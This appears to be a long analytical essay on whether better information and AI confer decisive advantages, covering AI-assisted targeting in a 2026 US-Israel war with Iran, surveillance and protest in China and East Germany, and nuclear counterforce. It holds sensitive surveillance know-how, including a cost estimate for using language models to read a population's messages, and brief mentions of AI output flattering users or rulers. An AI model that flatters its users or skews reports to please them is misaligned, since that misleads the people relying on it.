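Suppose the better-informed side wins 70 of every 100 battles. If writers on intelligence discuss a tenth of those victories but half of the 30 surprising defeats, their books will cover 7 victories and 15 defeats. A reader would conclude that the better-informed side wins only about a third of the time. Published accounts can also make intelligence look more useful than it was, because agencies like to publicise their successes and people who worked at Bletchley or the NSA wrote some of the best-known accounts of what they achieved.

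When intelligence helps prevent an attack, there may be no battle to study. If Israel had reinforced the border in the spring of 2023 and Hamas had called off its attack, critics might have accused the army of overreacting.

Better-informed sides also tend to be richer and better armed, so their wealth and weapons may explain their victories better than their knowledge does. After Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in 2020, many observers credited the drones that had exposed Armenian positions. *The Illusion of Transparency* points out that Türkiye had also supplied Azerbaijan with training, equipment and its own intelligence. For a fair test, researchers would need to take every battle in some period, judge which side knew more beforehand, and compare sides of similar strength. Records of what each commander knew are rarely complete enough for that.

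So the seven cases cannot show how often the better-informed side wins. They can still disprove a universal claim, because one clear exception is enough, regardless of how a historian chose it. Owens wrote that the side with much less fog and friction than its opponent "will win". On Crete, the British had far less fog than the Germans about what was coming, but they had plenty of friction because they had few radios and no air cover.

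## What did the 2026 war with Iran show?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The war that followed is the closest test so far of whether gathering large amounts of information gives an AI-enabled actor a decisive advantage. The attackers had spied on Iran for decades, soon controlled most of its airspace, and used the Maven Smart System to find and rank targets. Iran was much weaker and could see far less of its attackers. If deep knowledge and AI let a strong power impose its aims whatever the opponent does, the United States and Israel should have been able to impose theirs on Iran.

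### The twelve-day war of June 2025

An earlier war had shown how well Israel knew Iran. On 13 June 2025 Israeli strikes killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, several leading nuclear scientists, and the head of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects the regime and controls most of its missiles. The strikes also killed commanders of the IRGC's missile force who were together in an underground headquarters. Israeli agents had smuggled drones into Iran and launched them at air defences from inside the country. Within days Israel killed Ali Shadmani, who had just replaced a commander killed in the first attack, which showed that its sources were still working.

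American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran kept firing missiles at Israel until the ceasefire two days later, and the regime survived. The attack also left outsiders with less information. International inspectors had been measuring Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, but afterwards they could not confirm where more than 400 kilograms of it was. In November 2026 the head of Iran's atomic agency was still rejecting demands to inspect the bombed sites, according to *طهران تُلاعب الأمريكيين بورقة «هرمز»* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

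Iran arrested hundreds of people on suspicion of spying, but eight months later the attackers could still find its leaders. A government may know that its enemy has penetrated it without knowing how. Al Bayan reports that Iran's new supreme leader has ordered a radical overhaul of the intelligence services. The speaker of parliament, who announced the order, said the events of recent years had exposed large gaps in the services.

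### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The United States called its part of the 2026 war Operation Epic Fury. In the first 24 hours, more than 100 aircraft struck over 1,000 targets, while cyber and space operations disrupted Iranian communications, according to Pulse's *Pentagon Details Scope of Operation Epic Fury*. The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, and many other senior officials.

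US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, published running totals of targets. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) for 6 April, the 38th day, gives more than 13,000. Earlier sheets covered the first 13 days and the first 29 days. Most of the totals are lower bounds, so the daily averages below are approximate.

| Day of the campaign | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the row above |
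|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | over 1,250 | 250 |
| 13 | about 6,000 | 430 |
| 29 | over 11,000 | 310 |
| 33 | over 12,300 | 330 |
| 38 | over 13,000 | 140 |

The United States struck about four times as many targets on the first day as on the second. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, told senators that the result came from months of planning built on decades of experience, so much of the first day's target list probably existed before the war. The figure of 1,000 targets in a day, which press reports often cite as evidence of what AI can do, may therefore be better evidence of how many weapons the United States could launch at once than of how fast software finds new targets.

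The fact sheet lists types of target, from headquarters to ships and weapons factories, but does not define a target, so an airfield with 20 aircraft shelters could count as one or as 20. At a briefing on 8 April, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had struck more than 450 missile storage facilities and 800 drone storage facilities (CNN, *Pentagon Gives Update on Iran War After Ceasefire Reached*, 2026). In May, *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026) gave nearly the same numbers for strikes rather than facilities, with more than 450 on missile storage and systems and roughly 800 on drone storage and launching units. If the numbers refer to strikes, a bunker that the Americans bombed three times may count as three.

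In May, Cooper gave a total of more than 13,500 strikes. The categories he and Caine itemised add up to about 6,900, so about half the total has no published breakdown. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, an analysis for Newsweek (O'Connor, 2026), puts the total after one month at 13,000, but *12,300 Targets Struck, 13,000 Combat Flights in One Month of Iran Campaign* (Kurdistan24, 2026) gives CENTCOM's own figure for 1 April as 12,300. These differences are small, but it is unclear what CENTCOM was counting, so the total measures effort better than damage.

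### What officials credited to AI

Cooper said in March that AI tools helped American leaders make better decisions faster than the enemy could react, and that the tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time for intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

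An aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers about 170 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a missile warning delayed that long could arrive well after the crew had flown into the battery's range. In three seconds the aircraft covers about 400 metres. The shorter delay is a large benefit, but it comes from getting one urgent fact to the right crew, which doesn't require a vast archive on Iran. The warnings also did not make the aircraft safe from attack. Iran shot down two American jets on the Friday before the ceasefire, as PBS reported in *Hegseth says U.S. military has done its part for now*.

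Another clue to AI's effect is the number of "dynamic" targets, those that appeared during the fighting and that American forces attacked immediately. Caine counted more than 4,000, or about 105 a day. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, missions against time-sensitive and other priority targets averaged about 28 a day. The two categories may not match, one mission can hit several targets, and drones and radio links improved greatly between the wars. But an increase of this size is roughly what one would expect if AI had made targeting much faster, though Caine credited the command system and the skill of the force.

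These figures don't show whether AI found the right targets. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war, according to Newsmax. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a scholar and former naval intelligence officer argues that systems like Maven are only as good as the organisations that use them. The United States could use them in Iran because it had spent decades building the infrastructure and training people.

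### What Iran had left

On 8 April, the first day of a two-week ceasefire, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed a "decisive military victory" (Defense One, *Hegseth declares 'decisive military victory' in Iran*, 2026). He said Iran's navy was at the bottom of the sea and its missile programme was "functionally destroyed". That morning, the CNN correspondent Natasha Bertrand reported that Iran still had about half its missile-launching capability and thousands of attack drones. Iran could also still close the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf that used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil.

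Closing the strait takes much less force than winning a naval battle. Cooper estimated that American forces had eliminated more than 90 percent of over 8,000 Iranian naval mines. Eliminating 90 percent would leave about 800 mines, and even Caine's estimate of 95 percent would leave about 400. Caine also said that half of the IRGC's small attack boats had been sunk. The remaining mines and boats posed little threat to an American carrier but could still threaten tankers.

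Shipping is also vulnerable because a few successful attacks can deter many ships. A British naval monitor counted 17 attacks on ships in the region between 1 and 25 November. Al Bayan reports 36 crossings a day with American help during two days late that month. If that was typical, there was roughly one attack for every 50 assisted crossings. The owner of a tanker carrying two million barrels of oil might refuse to sail at that rate, even though a navy might consider 98 percent safe passage an excellent result.

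Iran has made passage through the strait costly and uncertain but has not stopped it, so O'Connor's description of the strait as "effectively blockaded" needs qualifying. *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP* (2026), a roundup of news reports, cites CENTCOM's claim that more than 4,000 commercial ships have crossed under American protection. It also cites estimates by the consultancy Rystad Energy that the region's oil flows reached 15 to 16 million barrels a day in October, nearly their prewar level, then fell to about 13 million in early November. But the regional total includes oil that Saudi Arabia sends by pipeline to the Red Sea, so it can recover while the strait remains dangerous.

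Iran's government also survived. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, although Hegseth said Mojtaba had been wounded and disfigured. Killing a leader shows that the attacker knew where he was, but his successor may be no more willing to make concessions. Israel had already shown in June 2025 that it could also kill a replacement. If Iranian officials expected to die whether or not they compromised, the threat of being killed gave them little reason to compromise. This may explain why Iran persisted, though nobody outside its leadership can confirm it.

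### When the targets ran out

The United States began a naval blockade of Iran on 13 April, according to *Hegseth Urges Iran to 'Choose Wisely' During Epic Fury Ceasefire, Blockade* (Lopez, 2026). In June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding mediated by Qatar and Pakistan, but it soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz. American forces resumed bombing in July in response to attacks on merchant ships.

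After two weeks of strikes, Cooper advised stopping because he considered the designated targets "mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report relayed by Güngör (2026) in *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets*. He thought the strikes had significantly weakened Iran's ability to attack ships but would achieve nothing more unless the United States returned to full-scale war. Caine warned at the same time that the supply of air-defence interceptors was running down. President Trump, who had been leaning towards a larger campaign, paused the strikes on 24 July.

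The list covered the area around the strait, though O'Connor treats it as a list of targets for all of Iran. According to Mail.ru's *Глава CENTCOM обозначил дальнейшие шаги по ударам по Ирану* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, Cooper suggested that American forces could next attack the 20 percent of Epic Fury's targets they had not yet destroyed. In April Hegseth had also named power plants, bridges and oil facilities as the next targets if Iran refused terms. The United States therefore still had things to bomb, but it had run short of targets whose destruction would make ships safer and have consequences the president would accept.

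AI can identify targets faster, but that helps less when few useful ones are left. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 targets whose destruction would help reopen a strait. Software that doubles the pace from 50 a day to 100 shortens the campaign from 20 days to ten. After that, the software helps only if it can find targets that people missed. Some of those may be hard to find however fast the software works, such as a mine in a fishing boat that looks like all the others.

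AVDD reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the chief of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, has threatened to attack American-owned data centres in the Middle East if the United States strikes again. A military whose AI depends on such centres would have more to defend, but the threat does not show that Iran could damage the systems CENTCOM uses.

On 4 December 2026 the war was still unresolved. Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* (2026). More tankers had come under attack. The United States had redirected at least 163 ships to enforce its blockade. Trump argued that this pressure made both a deal and further American strikes unnecessary, though he also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume bombing. The blockade may yet work, given that Iran's currency had fallen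 to a record low of more than three million rials to the dollar.

### Did the United States achieve its objectives?

Cooper said the campaign achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. The president had ordered the armed forces to destroy Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its arms industry, so that Iran could not rebuild the ability to project power beyond its borders. Cooper told the House committee that the campaign had damaged or destroyed over 85 percent of the arms industry, knocked out 82 percent of Iran's air-defence missile systems and sunk or wrecked 161 vessels. He expected Iran to have great difficulty sending advanced weapons to Hezbollah and its other allies. He told senators that Iran could no longer attack with the "mass and scale" of its earlier missile barrages, according to the War Department's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran*.

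These results are substantial, even though the percentages come from the side that did the bombing. Cooper also conceded that they would not last without continued vigilance. His assessment is weakest on the sea. In May he called what Iran had left a "nuisance capability" and said it could no longer deter American freedom of action there. By the autumn American forces were escorting merchant ships through the strait. Iran could not keep the US Navy out, but it was still enough of a threat to merchant ships that the navy had to spend months protecting them.

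Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. He said targeting systems produce as many potentially valuable targets as possible but do not assess whether hitting more of them will bring strategic success.

Feldstein's criticism fits Hegseth's briefing, which presented lists of destroyed weapons and dead officials as a historic victory. It fits Cooper less well, because in July he advised the president to stop when further strikes would achieve little. Cooper and Feldstein can also both be mostly right, because Cooper is judging whether the armed forces destroyed what the president told them to destroy, while Feldstein is judging whether that destruction got the United States what it wanted from Iran.

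On the second question, the evidence so far supports Feldstein. Hegseth said in April that Iran's acceptance of the ceasefire meant it would give up its nuclear material and never have a nuclear weapon, but by December the talks had been deadlocked for months. Ships could use the strait freely before the war, so even a full reopening would only restore what the United States and its partners already had. At home, Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to the Republicans' defeats in the midterm elections of 3 November. The campaign did not give the United States a decisive advantage, because Iran found a response that prevented the Americans from achieving their main aims.

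Other critics blame air power or the limits of AI. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), the strategist John Arquilla, an early theorist of information-age warfare, treats the war as another failure of strategic air power, which AI did not prevent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's post *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* (2026), which he calls a hot take, suggests that generative AI is bad at strategy because it lacks a good model of the world, handles new situations badly and flatters its users.

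Marcus presumes that American leaders used AI to plan their strategy, but he gives no evidence. One reader commented that before the war the Chinese model DeepSeek had put the odds of replacing the regime with one acceptable to Trump at basically zero. Nobody can check that anecdote, but it raises the possibility that a model could have given useful advice and leaders ignored it or never asked for it. Arquilla's explanation needs fewer assumptions. Long before anyone used AI to plan bombing campaigns, they destroyed a great deal without making governments give in.

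### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. O'Connor gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children.

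The school stood less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that the building was inside the base until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016. A record that still labelled it as part of the base in 2026 would therefore have been about ten years out of date. O'Connor cites several news reports in which American officials confirmed that the United States was involved. The reports blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI.

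How these three causes combined is not publicly known, and the Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings by late November. Maven might have added the school to the target list, or ranked it after a person added it. Its software might have copied an old label from a database, or an officer might have approved the target without checking a recent image. A warning might have gone to the wrong office. Each possibility would need a different remedy, and in some, AI would have contributed little to the error.

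The military made mistakes like this before it had such software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because the databases used to check targets did not show that the embassy had moved. But working faster produces more mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. If one entry in a thousand is dangerously out of date, a day with 1,000 targets will include one such entry on average, and a campaign with 13,000 targets will include 13. Reviewers also have less time to notice each one unless the military adds more reviewers.

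AI could also have helped to prevent the strike. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the wall and prompted an analyst to look again. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features like this, so they don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only automates existing tasks can make that kind of error faster. He thinks checking the result matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

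In another reported error, AI-generated intelligence led the United States to believe that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, CNN reported in September. American forces were already moving to force an inspection when the mistake was discovered, according to *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران* (2026), Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article. One source told CNN that the incident had nearly started a war. The account rests on unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, the error could have brought China, a far stronger opponent than Iran, into the war.

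### The war without AI

Nobody knows how the war would have gone without AI. The United States had overwhelmed weaker air defences before, and the pace of the campaign alone does not prove that AI made the difference. Cooper reported 10,200 sorties in 38 days for Iran, and the 30-day air campaign over Iraq in 2003 involved about four times as many. The two counts may not include the same kinds of flight.

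Suppose that without AI the Americans would have struck half as many targets a day, and so needed 76 days to strike 13,000. Iran would have had more time to move its launchers, and American forces would have used more of the interceptors that were running short by July. The published evidence is consistent with a slower campaign leaving much more of Iran's arsenal intact, in which case AI helped a great deal. It is also consistent with the war reaching the same deadlock a few weeks later, because Iran would still have had some mines, some drones and a government willing to use them.

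AI might also have affected the decision to attack. If American leaders expected to win quickly because they trusted AI to speed up targeting, they might not have gone to war in February without it. Feldstein says leaders were surprised when the war did not go as their theory predicted. This suggests they were overconfident, but it does not show that AI was the cause, because the success of the June 2025 strikes could also have made them overconfident.

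Investigators could use military records to measure AI's effect on the strikes. They could compare the targets that software proposed with those that analysts proposed, checking how many in each group were real targets, how long each took to approve and how many civilians died in the strikes on them. They could also compare headquarters that relied heavily on Maven with others that did similar work without it. These comparisons would not measure AI's effect on the war's outcome, because there was only one war and one Iranian government deciding how to respond.

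However much AI contributed, the war is still strong evidence that knowing enough to hit an adversary's most important targets does not guarantee that it will accept the attacker's terms. The attackers knew enough to kill Iran's supreme leader on the first day and to hit thousands of targets after that, but nine months later his son's government was still refusing their terms. If Iran eventually gives way, the blockade will be at least as plausible an explanation as the bombing.

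## Does surveillance defeat domestic opponents?

The United States and Israel could find Iran's leaders but could not make its government give in. A government that faces dissidents at home has an easier task. Its police, courts and prisons can already reach every opponent, so the fourth premise, the means to act, usually holds from the start. Often it just wants to stay in power, and for that it only has to keep its opponents from organising. It lacks knowledge of who they are, so this is the case where information is most likely to be decisive.

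### How one arrest can stop a demonstration

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes two information problems in dictatorships. Citizens who oppose the regime don't know how many others do, which makes it hard for them to act together. The regime doesn't know which citizens oppose it, because people hide views that could send them to prison. Xu divides opponents into radicals, who would start a protest, and moderates, who might join one. A regime that can't tell them apart has to buy off the moderates with welfare and public services for everybody. If it can identify the radicals, it can arrest them instead.

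Suppose a county of 500,000 people, about the Chinese average, has 100 radicals. With invented costs, benefits that keep the moderates at home cost 20 yuan per person a year, or 10 million yuan in total, and holding a prisoner costs 50,000 yuan. If the police know exactly who the radicals are, holding all 100 costs 5 million yuan. If only one in ten of the people they arrest is a radical, they have to hold 1,000 people to catch all 100, which costs 50 million yuan. Arrests are cheaper than benefits only if more than half of the prisoners are radicals.

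A few well-chosen arrests can be enough to prevent a mass protest, because people watch one another before they act. Suppose 100 townspeople hate the government. One would protest alone, another would join if one person was already in the street, a third if two were, and so on. Once the first goes out, the other 99 follow. But if the police have already arrested the second person, the first protests alone and the other 98 stay at home.

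Police can also tolerate more false alarms than an army can. A detector that classified 99 percent of the county's residents correctly would flag 99 of the radicals and about 5,000 other people. The police can visit them all or stop them from buying train tickets, and most of the harm falls on innocent people. But if the police arrest people almost at random, people have less reason to stay at home, because doing so no longer keeps them safe.

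China's Golden Shield Project links population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. An official in Sichuan told Xu in 2015 that the system alerts local police when a blacklisted petitioner (someone who travels to take complaints to higher authorities) books a ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing. The police then send officers to stop the trip.

Surveillance also affects people whom the police never visit. Xu found in experiments that both digital and in-person surveillance deter people from taking part in politics, according to the summary of a talk in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). He expects digital surveillance to spread without much resistance because it is less intrusive. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, tested its acceptance in two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China. They told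 some participants about the state's intention to control people and left others with only the benefits. They conclude that people weigh risks against benefits for each technology, and do not accept or reject surveillance as a whole. (People who hide their views from the police may also hide them from a survey.)

Fear of surveillance may also wear off. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reconsider how risky it is to disobey.

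### Arrests and unrest in China

The police introduced the Golden Shield earlier in some places than in others, so Xu could check whether spending and arrests changed more in the early counties. The first phase consisted mainly of databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and about 40 prefectures (each containing several counties) had completed it by 2005. The second phase put street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

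| Outcome | Difference in counties with the new system |
|---|---|
| Spending on public security (first phase) | 4 to 12 percent higher |
| Spending on welfare (first phase) | About 31 million yuan lower per county |
| Known political prisoners (cameras) | About 0.1 more per county each year, against an average of 0.13 |
| Hospital beds (cameras) | 2.4 percent fewer |
| Grain output (cameras) | About 5 percent lower |

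Welfare spending grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. Grain output is the weakest measure because counties can lose farmland as their towns grow. The rise in prisoners is proportionally large but amounts to only about 60 people a year across all the pilot counties. A few arrests may be enough, as the theory implies, or the human-rights groups that compile the lists may miss most of the prisoners.

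By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but his data can't show which.

The best evidence on whether AI reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of about three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter.

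Police buy facial recognition software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the software causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. When people are protesting somewhere in China, thunder, rain and other local conditions affect whether people elsewhere protest too. The researchers estimated how much unrest the weather should produce in each prefecture, then tested whether it produced less where the police already had more AI.

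An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter, and AI together with high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that filming a crowd does little unless software can identify the people in it. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect places with better technology. But the main estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with reductions from almost zero to about a half.

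Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their data cover mostly local unrest, and a national crisis may be different. In November 2022, after a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other heavily watched cities protested against Covid lockdowns, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper. Surveillance did not prevent the gatherings, though police filled the streets within days and used phone data to trace people who had been there. In December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The spread of the virus and the cost of lockdowns also gave it reasons to do so, but the protesters got much of what they wanted even though the police could identify them.

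### What the Stasi's informers cost

East Germany had one of the densest surveillance networks in history. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that in the 1980s the Stasi, the secret police, had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers. Together they made up about one in 75 East Germans. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The state could use these reports to keep a suspect out of university, block a promotion or make trouble for the whole family, often without a trial.

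Lichter and colleagues measured the lasting damage of Stasi surveillance by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. The central government set nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its territory, so these counties had much the same policies but different numbers of informers. After reunification, people from counties with one standard deviation more informers trusted strangers 0.1 standard deviations less, earned 84 euros a month less, and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

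These estimates cover the years after the regime fell, so they don't show how much its use of informers harmed it while it lasted. Facial recognition may do less damage to trust, because it doesn't require people to betray their friends. It has even helped industry in China, where Beraja and colleagues found that firms that won a police contract after local unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 49 percent.

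The Stasi found East Germany's dissidents but did not stop the protests of 1989. Kopstein, in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, writes that state security in Eastern Europe had thoroughly infiltrated the intellectuals, and argues that most of the long-term resistance came from workers. The crowds of 1989 included many more people than the known opposition groups. On 9 October thousands of people gathered in Karl Marx Square in Leipzig, and according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group had organised them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Surveillance is most effective at helping a state arrest organisers early, which can't stop a crowd that gathers without them.

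### Why dissent can surface without warning

The economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that a government that seems unshakeable can fall quickly because people who dislike it hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. A small, even accidental, rise in the opposition's apparent size can persuade some people to stop hiding their dislike, which makes the opposition look larger still and persuades others.

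In the town of 100, suppose the second person is more cautious and will join only if two others are already in the street. One person protests, 99 stay at home, and the government looks safe. If the second person then becomes willing to join just one other, all 100 come out. The townspeople hate the government no more than they did, and a camera would have recorded nothing unusual the day before. Because each person's decision depends on the others, one person's change of mind can start a demonstration that one arrest could have prevented.

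In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran said that revolutions would not surprise anyone if people had their preferences written on their foreheads. He recalled that a few weeks before the Russian Revolution of February 1917, Lenin told an audience he would never live to see it. But to predict a revolution, a government that knew everyone's preferences would also have to know how many others must protest before each person would join, and people may not know that about themselves until they see a crowd. Whether somebody will risk joining a march next month is therefore partly what the Butler Review calls a mystery, while their hatred of the regime is what it calls a secret.

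Susanne Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* studies 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. It treats them as a way for people to learn publicly what others had been hiding about the regime. The crowd also reduced fear. A protester whom Dale quotes in *Who were ‘the people’?* joined a demonstration alone, shouted "We are the people!" and recalled seeing the police without being afraid.

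### Would AI tell a ruler the truth?

People's fear of a ruler makes what they tell him less reliable. Xu notes that repression may worsen this problem over time by giving people another reason to hide their views. He thinks this gives regimes an incentive to keep much of their repression out of sight.

Officials have their own reasons to mislead their superiors. The careers of Chinese county leaders depend on keeping order, which gives them a motive to under-report unrest. In 1958 local officials in China greatly exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and a famine followed that killed tens of millions. In August 1989 Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, asked his commanders whether they were about to face an uprising like that of 17 June 1953. One of them replied that it would not happen, because their job was to prevent it.

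When people and officials are too frightened to tell a ruler the truth, AI could track what people do instead. Records of a sudden rise in ticket sales to the capital, or of a hundred phones in one church hall, reach a central computer without a county official's approval. The ruler could compare those records with the official's report and catch him lying.

Language models also let a state read nearly everything people write and say over a network. If each of East Germany's 16 million people had produced 2,000 words of messages and calls a day, the total would have been about 43 billion tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes) a day. At 10 cents per million tokens, a small model could read all of it for about $1.6 million a year. Intercepting the calls, transcribing them and checking the alarms would cost far more, but a state no longer needs 142,000 informers to listen. According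 to a 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, Israel's Unit 8200 has trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. The reporters could not establish whether the army had put it into use.

People can also falsify their behaviour by leaving their phones at home, using code words or no longer discussing politics. Kuran's argument also implies that even more complete records would not reveal every potential protester. Someone who would march only in a crowd of 10,000 may behave exactly like a loyal citizen until that crowd exists, so the model has no earlier behaviour to learn from. And a model trained on past arrests will flag people who resemble those the police have already caught. In East Germany, that could have meant flagging more intellectuals and fewer of the workers who would later protest.

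The model's output may also be biased towards what the regime wants to hear. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to deny that the party is unpopular could omit this from a summary for the party's leaders. A security service could train a separate model without that restriction, and would have good reason to because the model would save labour. But its officers would still decide which warnings to pass on, and an officer who fears blame for unrest could raise the threshold for an alert, just as officers could rewrite reports before AI.

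AI therefore probably helps a ruler more with finding organisers, who have to contact people and make plans, than with predicting when a crowd will form without them.

### Who will carry out the order?

East Germany's government survived a mass uprising in 1953 but not the one in 1989, even though it knew more about the second. In June 1953 the Stasi, its secret police, was three years old and did not foresee the strikes. *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021) says the uprising would arguably have brought down the regime if Soviet troops had not intervened. By 1989 the Stasi had decades of files, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would not send troops to save the regime. Police, soldiers and militia were ready in Leipzig on 9 October, but nobody ordered them to attack the protesters.

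Much else had changed by 1989, including the opening of Hungary's border with Austria, through which East Germans were leaving. But other cases also suggest that the loyalty of the security forces can matter more than the data they hold. In January 2011 the Egyptian army announced that it would not use force against the protesters in Cairo. President Mubarak, who had a huge secret police, resigned 11 days later. Soldiers face the same problem as protesters, because refusing an order is dangerous alone but much safer when a whole battalion refuses.

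A government that can pay for pensions, food and soldiers' wages has fewer angry citizens and fewer reluctant soldiers. In October 1989, East Germany's chief planner told the leadership that merely halting the growth of the country's foreign debt would mean cutting living standards by 25 to 30 percent the next year, a problem the Stasi's files could not have solved.

Automated enforcement could make a ruler less dependent on the people who carry out his orders. In a mild example from June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 people red, mostly to keep bank customers from protesting about frozen savings. The red codes barred them from public transport without any police officer having to agree to remove them. The city punished five officials after a public outcry, and when the customers gathered again in July, guards attacked them. Police forces may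 also need fewer people on the street. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks.

Armed robots would reduce a ruler's reliance on soldiers much further than surveillance does. If clearing a square takes 1,000 soldiers, the ruler needs hundreds of them to obey, and some may have relatives in the crowd. If 20 drone operators could do it, he could choose the most loyal people in the army. No government has yet kept power this way, and the machines would still need technicians, fuel and working radio links. Xu argues that digital surveillance lowers the risk of a coup by making dictators less reliant on their armies. Robots might raise that risk again, because a conspirator would need to win over only the few people who control them.

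Workers can strike, and drones that can clear a street can't make them run a power station. A company that supplies the AI can also refuse to help, as Anthropic did, but a supplier is easier to replace than strikers, at least until machines can do the strikers' work.

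## Could finding every nuclear weapon end deterrence?

A large nuclear power already has enough warheads to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons if it knows where they all are, much as police can usually arrest any dissident they identify. In most wars, better information only helps a side use its strength, but finding all of a rival's nuclear weapons might turn a standoff into a decisive advantage.

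Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. A counterforce strike targets an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. One that destroyed all of them, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", would leave the victim unable to retaliate. States guard against this through hardening (keeping missiles in reinforced silos), redundancy (having many weapons of different kinds) and concealment. Satellites can find silos, so whether an adversary could find every weapon depends mostly on whether it could find submarines and truck-mounted missiles, which rely on concealment.

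### How sure would an attacker have to be?

Suppose a country keeps its nuclear missiles on 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 percent. On average, 2.5 launchers survive. At 99 percent per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is still only about 61 percent. The table gives the chance of destroying every launcher for arsenals of different sizes.

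| Launchers | 95% chance of destroying each | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 13% | 82% |

Although destroying 95 percent of an enemy's tanks would be a great victory, a country that destroyed the same share of an enemy's nuclear missiles might still lose several cities to the remaining ones.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, expect AI to make nuclear weapons easier to find. But they doubt that it will let one major power disarm another, unless AI improves faster than the other side can adapt. They assessed AI's effect on deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained their reasoning in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

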